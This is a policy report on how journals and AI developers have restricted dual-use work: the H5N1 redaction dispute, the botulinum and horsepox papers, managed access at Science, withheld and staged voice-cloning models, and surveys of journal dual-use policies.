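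In late 2011 the board voted unanimously, according to Resnik, that neither paper should appear in full. Its non-binding advice to the journals was to publish the conclusions but leave out the experimental details and mutation data that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Publishing the conclusions would still warn the world that H5N1 could start a pandemic.

The plan also needed a second channel to give the missing details to health officials and flu researchers with good reason to see them, but nobody managed to set one up. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job.

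The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva in February 2012. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The two teams presented unpublished data at the meeting, clarified their findings and revised their papers. The US government then asked the board to review the papers again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out how the two sides disagreed:

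| Question | The 12 members in favour | The 6 members against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse Fouchier's paper soon? | No; the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes; they appeared to spread through the air and to be as lethal as the original strain |
| Would the mutation data help public health? | Possibly, by improving surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains | Not soon; surveillance could not spot such viruses in time, and the data might distract from the mutations arising in nature |
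| What about other countries? | Withholding the data could damage cooperation on pandemics | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits would not arrive quickly |

Eighteen members of the NSABB disagreed about what the virus could do, although they had all read the same manuscript, heard the same presentations and questioned its author. The majority still accepted the principle of redaction. The board advised that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a version that was both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. The majority thought the existing text did not contain such information, but the minority thought it did.

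The Dutch government had legal power over the text. According to Harris, it barred Fouchier from sending his paper to an American journal until he applied for an export licence, which he received. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the dispute delayed the papers by roughly half a year. The dispute also led to pauses in this type of research.

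The board's reasons for changing its mind are unclear. In its findings, it emphasized the clarified data and new evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild, while Berns thought the lack of a way to share the details also mattered. Pressure from abroad came in the same weeks. Neither journal published a redacted version, so the H5N1 case gives no evidence about how well redaction would have worked.

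### Why there was little between open and secret

American policy did not clearly provide for publishing a paper with parts withheld. A 1985 Reagan administration directive, NSDD-189, allowed scientists to publish the results of fundamental research freely unless the government classified them. Imperiale and Casadevall describe this as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, one of them in the Netherlands.

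Export law made it even harder to publish a paper with sensitive passages removed. American rules require a licence to send certain information about dangerous agents abroad, but they exempt fundamental research if its methods and results are published and shared broadly among scientists. An editor who removes a passage for safety may therefore remove its exemption too. The authors could then need a licence to show the passage to a colleague overseas, or even to a foreign scientist working in the United States. Germany and the United Kingdom make a similar distinction.

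This arrangement was especially bad for H5N1 because the people who most needed the missing details included health officials in countries where the virus was circulating among birds, and American scientists would have had the most trouble sending the details to them. Harris also describes a diplomatic risk. In 2011, after years of argument, governments had agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Both the board and WHO feared that countries would be less willing to share samples if they could not see the research.

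Harris was less troubled by export licences than most scientists would be. She argued that requiring a licence does not mean refusing one, and that in a very rare case the requirement would give governments an orderly legal way to decide who should see a redacted passage. That holds for a single paper with a few known readers, but licensing would work less well in an outbreak, when hundreds of laboratories might want the same information in the same week.

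In March 2012 the board called on the government to "expeditiously develop" a way to give vetted people controlled access to sensitive findings. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. In 2018 Imperiale and Casadevall were still asking for a national body that could help journals decide what to publish.

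### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

The clearest example of redaction came a year after the H5N1 papers. A team had found what it took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, which the available antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how the team asked to publish without placing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, since the sequence could make the toxin easier to acquire. The editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed after consulting the team and several US government agencies. The journal published two papers without the sequence and promised to keep the data confidential until an antidote was available.

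Later work found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, so the condition for releasing the sequence had, in effect, been met before the journal set it. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that withholding the sequence was responsible, given what the authors believed at the time, but that it also kept other laboratories from checking the claim that no antidote existed. Had the claim been right, withholding the sequence would also have slowed those laboratories' work on an antidote. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* likewise argues that the decision may have increased risk as well as reducing it, because the announcement publicised the claim while the people best placed to correct it lacked the data.

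The journal succeeded with botulinum where the H5N1 plan had failed, partly because its task was easier. The sensitive material was a single sequence, which the editors could remove while leaving the papers readable. The researchers wanted it removed, and only one journal was involved. None of this was true of H5N1. But like the H5N1 plan, the botulinum arrangement gave other scientists no routine way to apply for the missing data. If a few vetted laboratories had had the sequence, they might have discovered the mistake sooner.

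In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) group it with the papers on the 1918 flu and H5N1 bird flu, and work on H7N1, another bird flu, as cases where the editors, journal committees or outside bodies who reviewed the work ended up in favour of publishing.

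Scientists had already built a virus from scratch before horsepox; the poliovirus paper appeared 16 years earlier. Each such publication makes the next one look like a smaller step. The "boiling frog" worry about successive AI models applies here too, and more seriously, because horsepox is much closer to smallpox than poliovirus is.

Authors can now also avoid the process by posting a preprint, a version of the paper put online before peer review. Musunuri and colleagues call this the loss of a safeguard, but add that nobody knows how reliably peer reviewers spot dual-use risks.

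### Managed access at *Science* in 2025

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft and several partners on AI protein design and the safety screening of DNA orders. Some of the paper's data and code are not public. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds them and decides who may have them. This arrangement provides the mechanism that the board wanted in 2012.

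Under the scheme described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material openly once the risk has passed. Microsoft paid for an endowment meant to fund the scheme permanently, and the plan is for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for managing hazardous information.

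Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said in a company podcast that outside experts had given the team contradictory advice about how much to disclose. The team compromised by leaving some details out of the paper it submitted, but the peer reviewers at *Science* wanted some of them included. The access scheme, which the team had not originally planned, was a way to satisfy the reviewers without publishing everything.

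It also let the authors publish more. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the same podcast that they restored a lot of information between the December 2024 preprint and the final paper. For each item, the authors had asked what a wrongdoer might do with it and whether releasing it would change the risk, given the tools already available to anyone. This is the marginal-risk test that AI developers apply to model weights, applied here to individual parts of a paper.

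Earlier reviews of the same project had pushed towards cutting information. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, one of the partners, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. He added that there was little hard evidence to settle such disagreements, since nobody could responsibly make the proteins to find out how dangerous they were. Such a process tends to remove too much. A tiered scheme helps because a worried reviewer can ask for an item to be moved up a tier instead of deleted.

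It is not yet clear how well the scheme works. Microsoft does not say how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused, or how long a decision takes. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because the authors were willing, the company had money for an endowment, and the sensitive material was easy to separate from the argument. An academic virologist with a disputed manuscript may have none of these advantages.

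Simpler forms of managed access are common in biology. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that many human genome databases screen their users. GISAID, the main international database of flu sequences, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users.

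Carter and Butchello propose sorting biological AI tools into levels of risk and fully opening only those in the lowest level. Developers could check users of a riskier tool less strictly if they hosted it than if they released its weights, because they could monitor how people used the hosted version. Voice-cloning companies also rely on this ability to monitor hosted models.

At the National Academies workshop, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published the framework, said that running these schemes would take a lot of money and that academic groups and small companies would need government help. The company EvolutionaryScale had tried another approach, leaving millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew of the company said this made the model worse at some tasks involving viruses and so less useful to people developing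 vaccines.

### The case for redaction and the case against

Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, defended the original advice, arguing that the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefits. He said the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need, or to let the United States dominate a decision that concerned everyone. His argument depends on a paper being able to warn the public without including the details needed to make the virus. If most of the public benefit comes from learning that H5N1 can adapt to mammals, and most of the danger comes from the exact mutations, then removing the mutations loses little of the benefit.

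The board's majority came to doubt this. By March 2012, new evidence from infected birds and people suggested that knowing the specific mutations might help officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, so withholding them could weaken the warning. The minority replied that surveillance systems were too slow to use the information. That was a good argument in 2012, but it supports waiting until surveillance improves, not permanent secrecy.

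In 2012 Osterholm and David Relman, a microbiologist who had served with him on the board, took the case for restriction further by calling for an international group of scientists with no stake in the research, together with security experts, to make decisions about such work. Bruce Alberts, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, wanted an international system that would also pass unpublished details to those who needed them. Harris explained that outsiders might be necessary because researchers build careers on striking results, colleagues on review committees do not want their own projects held up next, and editors dislike censorship. The NSABB itself relied for money and staff on the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in question.

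Fouchier thought critics exaggerated the danger. Imperiale and Casadevall cite him for estimates that put the chance of a serious laboratory accident near zero, while other scientists calculated that one was likely in the near future. The dispute was about the safety of the work, but it also matters for publication, because a full paper makes it more likely that other laboratories will repeat the experiments. This had been one of the NSABB's secondary concerns. The letter from the WHO meeting put more weight on international cooperation. A later WHO consultation, in 2013, found that there was still no global framework for dual-use research.

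Imperiale and Casadevall objected mainly to the timing of the review, much as the Fink committee had in 2004 and the NSABB did in 2012. Journals are also badly placed to judge the danger, because the official definition of DURC depends on what someone can "reasonably" anticipate, and most editors lack the expertise to make that judgment. Imperiale and Casadevall wanted funders and scientists to decide before the experiment whether the scientific question was important enough to justify the risk.

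The weakness of early review is that nobody yet knows the result. Before the ferret experiments, it was uncertain whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and a failed experiment would have produced a much less worrying paper. Some check after the experiment therefore seems unavoidable. But early review, unlike redaction, can stop dangerous information from being produced, and it gives authors and funders time to agree on how to share the results.

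### Attacks that did not happen

None of these histories includes a count of misuse. No record exists of attacks that a redaction prevented, and one could hardly exist, because someone who abandons an attack for lack of the redacted sequence does not report it. No known attack drew on any of the papers published in full, but this is reassuring about the 1918 papers only to the extent that somebody both wanted to use them in an attack and was able to.

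The cases are also a skewed sample because they include only papers that somebody noticed. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* suggests that reviewers have flagged so few papers partly because few scientists think about how others might misuse their work. A system that relies on researchers to report themselves will miss whatever they overlook. When Harris spoke in 2016, official American policy also formally covered only research on 15 agents and toxins at institutions that received federal funding for the life sciences. Her count would also leave out cases in which an editor quietly persuaded an author to drop a paragraph.

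Managed access could at least produce better records than redaction has, because IBBIS necessarily learns who applies for the *Science* data, why they want it and whom its committee rejects. Published totals would show whether legitimate researchers were getting access and how long they waited, but would not cover attackers who never applied.

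## Speech models withheld, staged or opened: case histories

Biology journals published nearly every paper that worried their editors. Developers of speech models have withheld work more often, but usually only part of it. They commonly publish a paper about a voice-cloning model and post some recordings, but keep the weights private. How much this achieves depends on how soon someone else publishes comparable weights. Researchers often test new and old speech models on the same recordings, so that delay can be roughly estimated.

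### Joe Rogan's voice, 2019

In May 2019 Dessa, a Toronto start-up, posted fake recordings of the podcaster Joe Rogan talking about a chimpanzee hockey team. The company's researchers said they could type any phrase and the model would speak it in his voice. Axios (2019) pointed out that fake voices already existed but that the quality of this one was new.

Dessa released the recordings, but Vice reported that the company would not share models, source code or datasets for the time being. Dessa promised a technical overview within days. It also published a list of possible misuses, which, according to Futurism's *Faux Rogan*, included impersonating a government official to enter a high-security building and impersonating a politician to manipulate an election.

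Dessa did not expect its restraint to stop any of this. HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI* reports that the company thought others would inevitably build such systems and wanted the public to hear about them first. Dessa also set up a website where visitors could test whether they could tell the real Rogan from the fake. A quiz like this teaches people that fakes are convincing but gives them no way to verify a caller's identity.

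Dessa later made a fake video of Rogan and again did not release the model, code or data. BroBible's *AI Perfectly Recreates Joe Rogan Deepfake On Audio And Video* quotes Dessa's claim to have made "a significant contribution to the field of deepfake detection", but that contribution concerned video and would not have helped anyone screen a phone call for cloned voices.

This kind of system was a greater threat to Rogan than to ordinary people because he had published an enormous amount of recorded speech. Vice noted that a similar project imitating the psychologist Jordan Peterson had needed at least six hours of audio. But it also mentioned programs such as Lyrebird that needed only a few minutes, so there were other ways to clone a voice even though Dessa withheld its system.

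### VALL-E and Voicebox: the paper without the weights

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. They published a paper and sample recordings but not the weights. Meta did much the same with Voicebox in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse. A year later, Microsoft described VALL-E 2 and said it had no plans to put the model into a product or widen access to it. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* credits VALL-E 2 with reaching human parity on two standard tests, one based on LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings.

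One team soon rebuilt VALL-E from Microsoft's paper. *Amphion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's open toolkit for generating audio, which was designed to be easy for beginners. The team trained its own VALL-E on 45,000 hours of speech, compared with Microsoft's 60,000, and released it. Earlier open copies had typically used a few hundred hours.

Their copy scored 0.51 for similarity to the target speaker, the same as Microsoft's original, and made slightly fewer word errors, 3.4% against 3.8%. The two tests used clips of different lengths, so the comparison is inexact, but it is about as close as outsiders could get without the original weights.

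The toolkit uses the MIT licence, which is very permissive and does not forbid impersonation. Wang and colleagues also listed 15 other open audio toolkits. Three of them (MockingBird, OpenVoice and PaddleSpeech) could already copy a new voice from a sample.

Microsoft withheld the weights and published the method, so its imitators could skip the research but still had to do all the training themselves. A well-equipped university group could do that training. *MaskGCT* (2024) describes a stronger voice-cloning model that its developers trained on eight graphics processors and 100,000 hours of speech from an existing dataset.

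### Voice Engine, stage by stage

OpenAI widened access to its model Voice Engine in steps, and kept its most dangerous ability, copying a voice the user chooses, for the last of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) gives the dates:

| Date | Who had access | Whose voices |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI's own staff | Public and private samples, for internal tests |
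| Summer 2023 | Senior policymakers, at demonstrations | Not stated |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users, through Voice Mode | Preset voices recorded by professional actors |
| November 2023 | Software developers, through a programming interface | Six preset voices, also from actors |
| March 2024 | A small group of trusted partners | Custom voices, each from a 15-second sample |

OpenAI's partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get explicit approval from the original speaker, and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored how the partners used the model.

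Restricting users to preset voices is a sensible limit. It makes a model nearly useless to a fraudster who wants to sound like a particular person's daughter, but barely affects someone who wants a blog post read aloud and has six voices to choose from. A preset voice can still read out a scam script, but many scams already work with a human caller reading the script. OpenAI restricted audio output in its later model GPT-4o to preset voices for the same reason.

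In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that Voice Engine was not yet widely available and left open whether it ever would be. It did not report how many partners broke the rules or how many attempts at misuse its monitoring caught. Those figures would have been useful because this was one of the few cases in which a developer could monitor everyone using its cloning tool.

### How long open weights took to catch up

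Researchers usually judge a voice clone by speaker similarity. A program trained to recognise speakers turns each recording into a list of numbers, and researchers calculate how closely the clone's list matches the real person's. A perfect match scores 1. In the *MaskGCT* tests on LibriSpeech, genuine recordings scored only 0.68, because nobody sounds exactly the same twice. A clone that scores about 0.68 is therefore as close to the sample as another recording of the real speaker would be.

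The table uses these scores where they exist. The table gives a range or an upper limit where the month of an open release is uncertain.

| Withheld model | Similarity | Open-weight match | Similarity | Delay in months | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessa's Rogan voice (May 2019) | None published | None identified | – | Unknown | No shared test |
| VALL-E (January 2023) | 0.50 | XTTS v2, available by March 2024 | 0.51 | 14 at most | Fair; listeners preferred VALL-E |
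| VALL-E (January 2023) | 0.51 | Amphion's copy, November 2023 to September 2024 | 0.51 | 10 to 20 | Good; same design |
| Voicebox (June 2023) | 0.64 | MaskGCT, September 2024 to January 2025 | 0.69 | 15 to 19 | Poor; Voicebox's score is in doubt |
| VALL-E 2 (June 2024) | Human parity on LibriSpeech | MaskGCT, September 2024 to January 2025 | 0.69 on LibriSpeech | 3 to 7 | Uncertain; same benchmark, but no side-by-side comparison |
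| Voice Engine (previewed March 2024) | None published | None identified | – | Unknown | No shared test |

Whether XTTS v2, from the company Coqui, matched VALL-E depends on the measure. It did on computed similarity, but human listeners rated its similarity 3.02 out of 5 and VALL-E's 3.47. *VoiceCraft* (2024) introduced an open model in March 2024 that is a closer match by ear. Listeners in the *MaskGCT* tests rated that model 3.52, although its computed similarity was only 0.45. Both comparisons suggest a delay of no more than 14 months.

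Voicebox is harder to rank because its published similarity scores vary. *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) lists it twice, at 0.64 and 0.48, and *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025) gives it 0.50. Without the weights, outsiders have to use the developer's samples or build their own version, and the results can differ a great deal. If one of the lower scores is right, XTTS v2 had caught up by March 2024, and Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox delayed public access to a comparable model by nine months at most.

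The length of the delay depends on the test used. On accented English, *MaskGCT* scores Voicebox at 0.475 and CosyVoice, an open model from Alibaba, at 0.653. CosyVoice was available by September 2024, so by this test the delay would be 15 months or less.

A bigger problem with all of these figures is that they may not show when a model became good enough for fraud. *MaskGCT* notes that similarity scores mainly reflect a voice's timbre and largely miss accent and emotion. Nobody has established what score a fraudster needs, and a frightened parent on a poor phone line may not need much convincing. If 0.45 is enough, matching VALL-E was never the relevant threshold, and the delay that mattered for fraud may have been shorter than any in the table.

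Open models kept improving after they caught up. In April 2026 two researchers released T5Gemma-TTS, trained on about 170,000 hours of English, Chinese and Japanese speech. It beat XTTS v2 on speaker similarity in Japanese, 0.677 to 0.622, and about matched it in Korean, which was not in T5Gemma-TTS's training data. At least in the major languages, fraudsters can now download most of what a developer would keep from them by withholding a voice-cloning model.

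### VibeVoice: eleven days in the open

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, with voices copied from sample clips. On 5 September Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code. Its *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

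A copy of the project's instructions, *VibeVoice-TTS*, is blunter, with the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation steps. Neither notice describes or quantifies the misuse. An earlier notice from Microsoft (2025) implied that the removal might be temporary, since the company had disabled the project "until we are confident" about it. The later notice omits both that phrase and the code.

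Microsoft took down the weights of only the larger of VibeVoice's two main models. The smaller one, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, can also clone voices, and its download page still listed the weights in August 2026.

The larger model also remained available. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* offers a copy, together with the code that Microsoft removed. The studio says the weights came from a user who uploaded them on 4 September, as Microsoft was withdrawing the release, and argues that the original MIT licence still applies. Another copy, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, is adapted for a widely used software library and was also online in August 2026.

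Withdrawing the release probably deterred some casual users who followed Microsoft's link and gave up when it failed. But anyone who searched for a few minutes could still get the model, because eleven days of open access had made it permanently available.

Microsoft released VibeVoice with safeguards. The model card for Microsoft Research's *VibeVoice 1.5B* lists a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and logs of requests that the company could search for patterns of abuse. AEmotion Studio says that these protections are part of the weights, but the logs cannot be, because weights stored on a private computer do not send data to Microsoft. The disclaimer and watermark may have reduced misuse, but Microsoft still found enough of it to withdraw the code.

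In December 2025 Microsoft released its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, again with open weights, but this time supplied the voices already encoded "to mitigate deepfake risks". Users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the company. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft has not published the component that turns a new recording into a usable voice, so users have only the 25 voices that came with the model.

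Withholding the component applies OpenAI's idea of preset voices to a model that people can download. This is more promising than deleting a model after release, because no earlier public version of the component exists for anyone to copy. The protection will last only until somebody builds a replacement, and it doesn't affect the other open models that clone voices freely. But it lets a developer share a speech model for research or for reading text aloud without also releasing a cloning tool.

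### Licences, data and invited testers

AudioCALM, a 2026 model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, generates speech, music and other sounds, and can clone a voice from a three-second sample. In *AudioCALM*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) plan to release the weights under a research licence that forbids cloning a voice without consent, impersonating identified people, and using the model for surveillance, harassment or fraud. They do not claim that these clauses would be enough to stop "a determined adversary", and they say the release also needs work by others on detecting synthetic audio and tracing its source.

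They are right not to claim more, because someone about to defraud a bank is already willing to break the criminal law and is unlikely to worry about a software licence. The VibeVoice model card also ruled out impersonation without recorded consent, but Microsoft found misuse within days.

A licence has more influence over those with something to lose, such as companies and universities. It may also give the developer grounds to ask a website to remove an unauthorised copy. Microsoft had little basis for such a request because it had released VibeVoice under a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute it.

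AudioCALM poses little added risk for voice cloning because better cloning models are already available. On a test of English speech, Liu and colleagues scored their model at 0.668 for similarity and CosyVoice 3.0, which anyone can download, at 0.697. A fraudster would therefore gain little by choosing AudioCALM, whatever its licence terms.

Sometimes the sensitive part of a release is the data. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can tell who said what in a recording of several people. Most relied on the words and largely ignored the voices. To train a better system, they used a voice-cloning model to put one real speaker's words into another's voice, producing about 20,000 clips and 60,000 questions.

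A collection like this contains convincing imitations of real people, which is a reasonable argument for giving it only to applicants who identify themselves. The check would be easy for legitimate users, since they are likely to be a few research groups with university addresses. It would do more to protect the people whose voices were recorded than to prevent fraud, because a fraudster has no use for clips of strangers in meetings.

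The project also shows how a complete ban on sharing cloning models would hinder research. Lee and colleagues used one cloning model to make the training clips and a different one for the test, so that their system could not succeed just by learning the quirks of a single model. Researchers who work on detecting fake speech also need a variety of models.

### Dessa again, 2026

Some former members of the start-up Dessa now run a small laboratory at Block, the payments company, and in October 2026 they reused the name for a new speech model. Block's *Dessa* describes a system that learned to talk only from recordings of human conversation, without text. It listens while it speaks, and it interrupts, laughs and sighs as people do.

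Block has released recorded conversations and offered early access to "a small group of AI safety researchers" so they can look for risks the company has not anticipated. Anyone interested can contact the company. Block does not say how it will choose the researchers, whether they may publish what they find, or what sort of finding would stop a wider release. A neutral board to choose the testers, like the one some researchers proposed after GPT-2, would be useful.

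Dessa poses a different risk from the models described so far, which is that people may not realise they are talking to a machine. Block says that the model picks its own voice and personality, and it describes no feature for copying a particular person. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argues that listeners used to know at once from a robotic voice that nobody was there, and that the warmth that reassures an elderly caller will also disarm her when a scammer uses it.

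A consent check would not help with this because there is no original speaker to ask. Access limits might help, but only while Block keeps the weights private, since the model already runs on a high-end laptop.

### Is "too dangerous to release" a form of marketing?

Academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and speech developers have faced similar suspicion. Saying that a product is too convincing to release also advertises its quality. Vice observed in 2019 that more and more start-ups were making fake versions of famous people while emphasising how such fakes could affect society. Dessa benefited from the attention. Its first fake of Rogan made the news, and its second was the subject of an episode of *The Weekly*, a *New York Times* television programme.

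Outsiders also cannot confirm from demonstrations alone that a model is as good, or as dangerous, as its developer says. Dessa chose which recordings to publish in 2019, and Croucher notes that Block's 2026 preview relies on hand-picked examples too.

A company that sells access to a hosted model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, because it would lose customers by giving them away. Withholding the weights is therefore consistent with both its business interest and its safety argument, which makes it very hard to infer the motive from the decision. Voice Engine is a partial exception, because OpenAI gave up sales by limiting custom voices to a few partners.

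The VibeVoice withdrawal is harder to explain as marketing. Microsoft had already received credit for the open release, and it had to admit publicly that people were misusing the model. The withdrawal also disappointed the researchers Microsoft had hoped to attract.

A developer's motive for withholding a model matters less than critics suggest. A developer who withholds a model purely for publicity still keeps it away from fraudsters, and even sincere concern achieves nothing if an equivalent is already online. Motive still matters because a developer who mainly wants attention has no reason to use the delay to build defences.

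### What happened during the delays

Defenders made some use of the time. Meta's researchers built a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. OpenAI hoped its preview of Voice Engine would educate the public, help develop policies that protect people's voices, speed up work on tracing the origin of recordings, and encourage banks to stop verifying customers by voice.

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. That was 16 months after the preview and two and a half years after VALL-E. A longer delay might not have helped much, since those institutions had already been warned and had not acted.

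None of the developers measured whether withholding a model reduced misuse. Nobody has reported a fraud that used VALL-E or Voicebox, but outsiders never had the weights, so we can't infer from this how much fraud people committed with other tools. Microsoft is the only one of these developers to have reported misuse of its own model, VibeVoice, which it had released openly. One would expect this if openness makes misuse easier, but Microsoft gave no figures. Several other open models could also clone voices by August 2025, so some of the same people would probably have used one of those if Microsoft had withheld VibeVoice.

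The evidence that withholding delayed access is better, at least for people who needed a model they could run privately. If Microsoft had published VALL-E's weights in January 2023, open voice cloning of that quality would probably have arrived 10 to 14 months earlier. The effect on misuse depends on how many fraudsters wanted a private model at that time and could have run one, which nobody has estimated.

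The cases also suggest a change to Commey's model of delay, which assumes that opportunists almost never find a substitute for a restricted tool. That may be accurate for a while, but once XTTS v2 was online, an opportunist needed only to find the download page, and beginner-friendly toolkits removed much of the remaining difficulty. A constant rate of finding substitutes does not capture this well, because a release by someone else can end the delay for all unskilled users at once.

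People willing to use a hosted service hardly had to wait for voice cloning, because the start-up ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023, the same month Microsoft described VALL-E. ElevenLabs had built its product before it could have known what Microsoft would do, which is also evidence against the claim that Microsoft's caution let less careful firms take the market.

OpenAI's restraint is a more plausible example of displacement. From March 2024 it had a cloning tool that it could have sold, but only its partners could use it. Other customers who wanted a custom voice had to buy from another company or download a model, and some surely did. Whether this made misuse more likely depends on how carefully the other companies checked that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

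## Surveys of journals, preprints and model papers

Several researchers have surveyed large numbers of journals, preprints and speech papers to find out how often anyone considers misuse before publication. Disputed papers and withheld models are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because people remember them for the alarm they caused. The researchers counted policies, flags and statements, which are much easier to count than attacks or frauds.

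### What editors report

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 12 of the 155 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy would involve two methods of peer review.

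Those comments cast doubt on the 5.8% figure, since editors who do not know the term are unlikely to know how many such papers they have seen. The 7.7% share with a policy may be too high, because editors who had one had more reason to reply. If none of the 245 journals that did not reply had a policy, the share in the whole sample was 3%.

Patrone, Resnik and Chin surveyed 127 chief editors in 27 countries for a study published in 2012. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds. About three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider such risks, but they disagreed widely on how to do it. The absence of refusals is consistent with Harris's count of two known rejections across all journals. If 2% of editors had refused a paper, a random sample of 127 would still include none of them about 8% of the time,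 so the survey does not prove that refusals are extremely rare.

Other surveys had weaker samples. Oltmann (2015), in *Dual Use Research*, emailed 7,500 editors across many sciences, and about one in ten replied. The NSABB surveyed selected journals online in 2010 and called its own evidence "anecdotal, not systematic".

In 2025 Hurst and Bobier examined the editorial policies of leading journals, as ranked by Google Scholar and Scimago. Roughly half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of the AI journals. Resnik's team sampled journals at random, whereas leading journals have more staff and more to lose, so the difference between its 7.7% and the newer life-science figure is not evidence of a rise of that size. The AI figure is also weak evidence about voice cloning, since speech researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

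A dual-use policy may commit a journal to very little. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher Springer reserves the right to consult experts and says it "may" send a manuscript for a special review of its dual-use risk. Springer declines a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit. A journal under these rules counts as having a policy even if its editors never apply them.

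Some journals have a dual-use policy but no papers to apply it to. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking papers for dual-use potential in 2009, and by mid-2012 it had not received one that raised concern. Its science editor was not surprised, because most such research falls outside the journal's subject.

### How many papers reviewers flag

Counts of manuscripts are more informative than surveys because they show how many papers passed through the process. Brian Rappert, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, collected the two journal figures below in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The other two come from National Institutes of Health (NIH) researchers, who checked documents from earlier stages of research.

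| What people checked | Number checked | Flagged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at the American Society for Microbiology's journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 (0.02%) | Extra biosecurity review |
| Biology manuscripts at Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 (0.04%) | No rejections on these grounds |
| Annual progress summaries sent to NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | 2.9% | Figure is for the first screening only |
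| Research registered with NIH's biosafety committee, 2004–2008 | 734 | 1.6% | Closer review found nothing readily usable for harm |

The NIH researchers flagged at least 40 times the share of documents that Nature Publishing Group did. Part of the gap may be due to the material, since NIH funds a lot of disease research. But the NIH researchers also read every document for dual-use potential, while journal editors mainly judge whether the science is good. The number of flags therefore depends heavily on how hard people look and how broadly they define the problem.

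### Screening preprints by computer

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.

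Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), and three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five to pick out risky technical detail. GPT-4.1 scored every paper three times, and 232 papers were flagged because their average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

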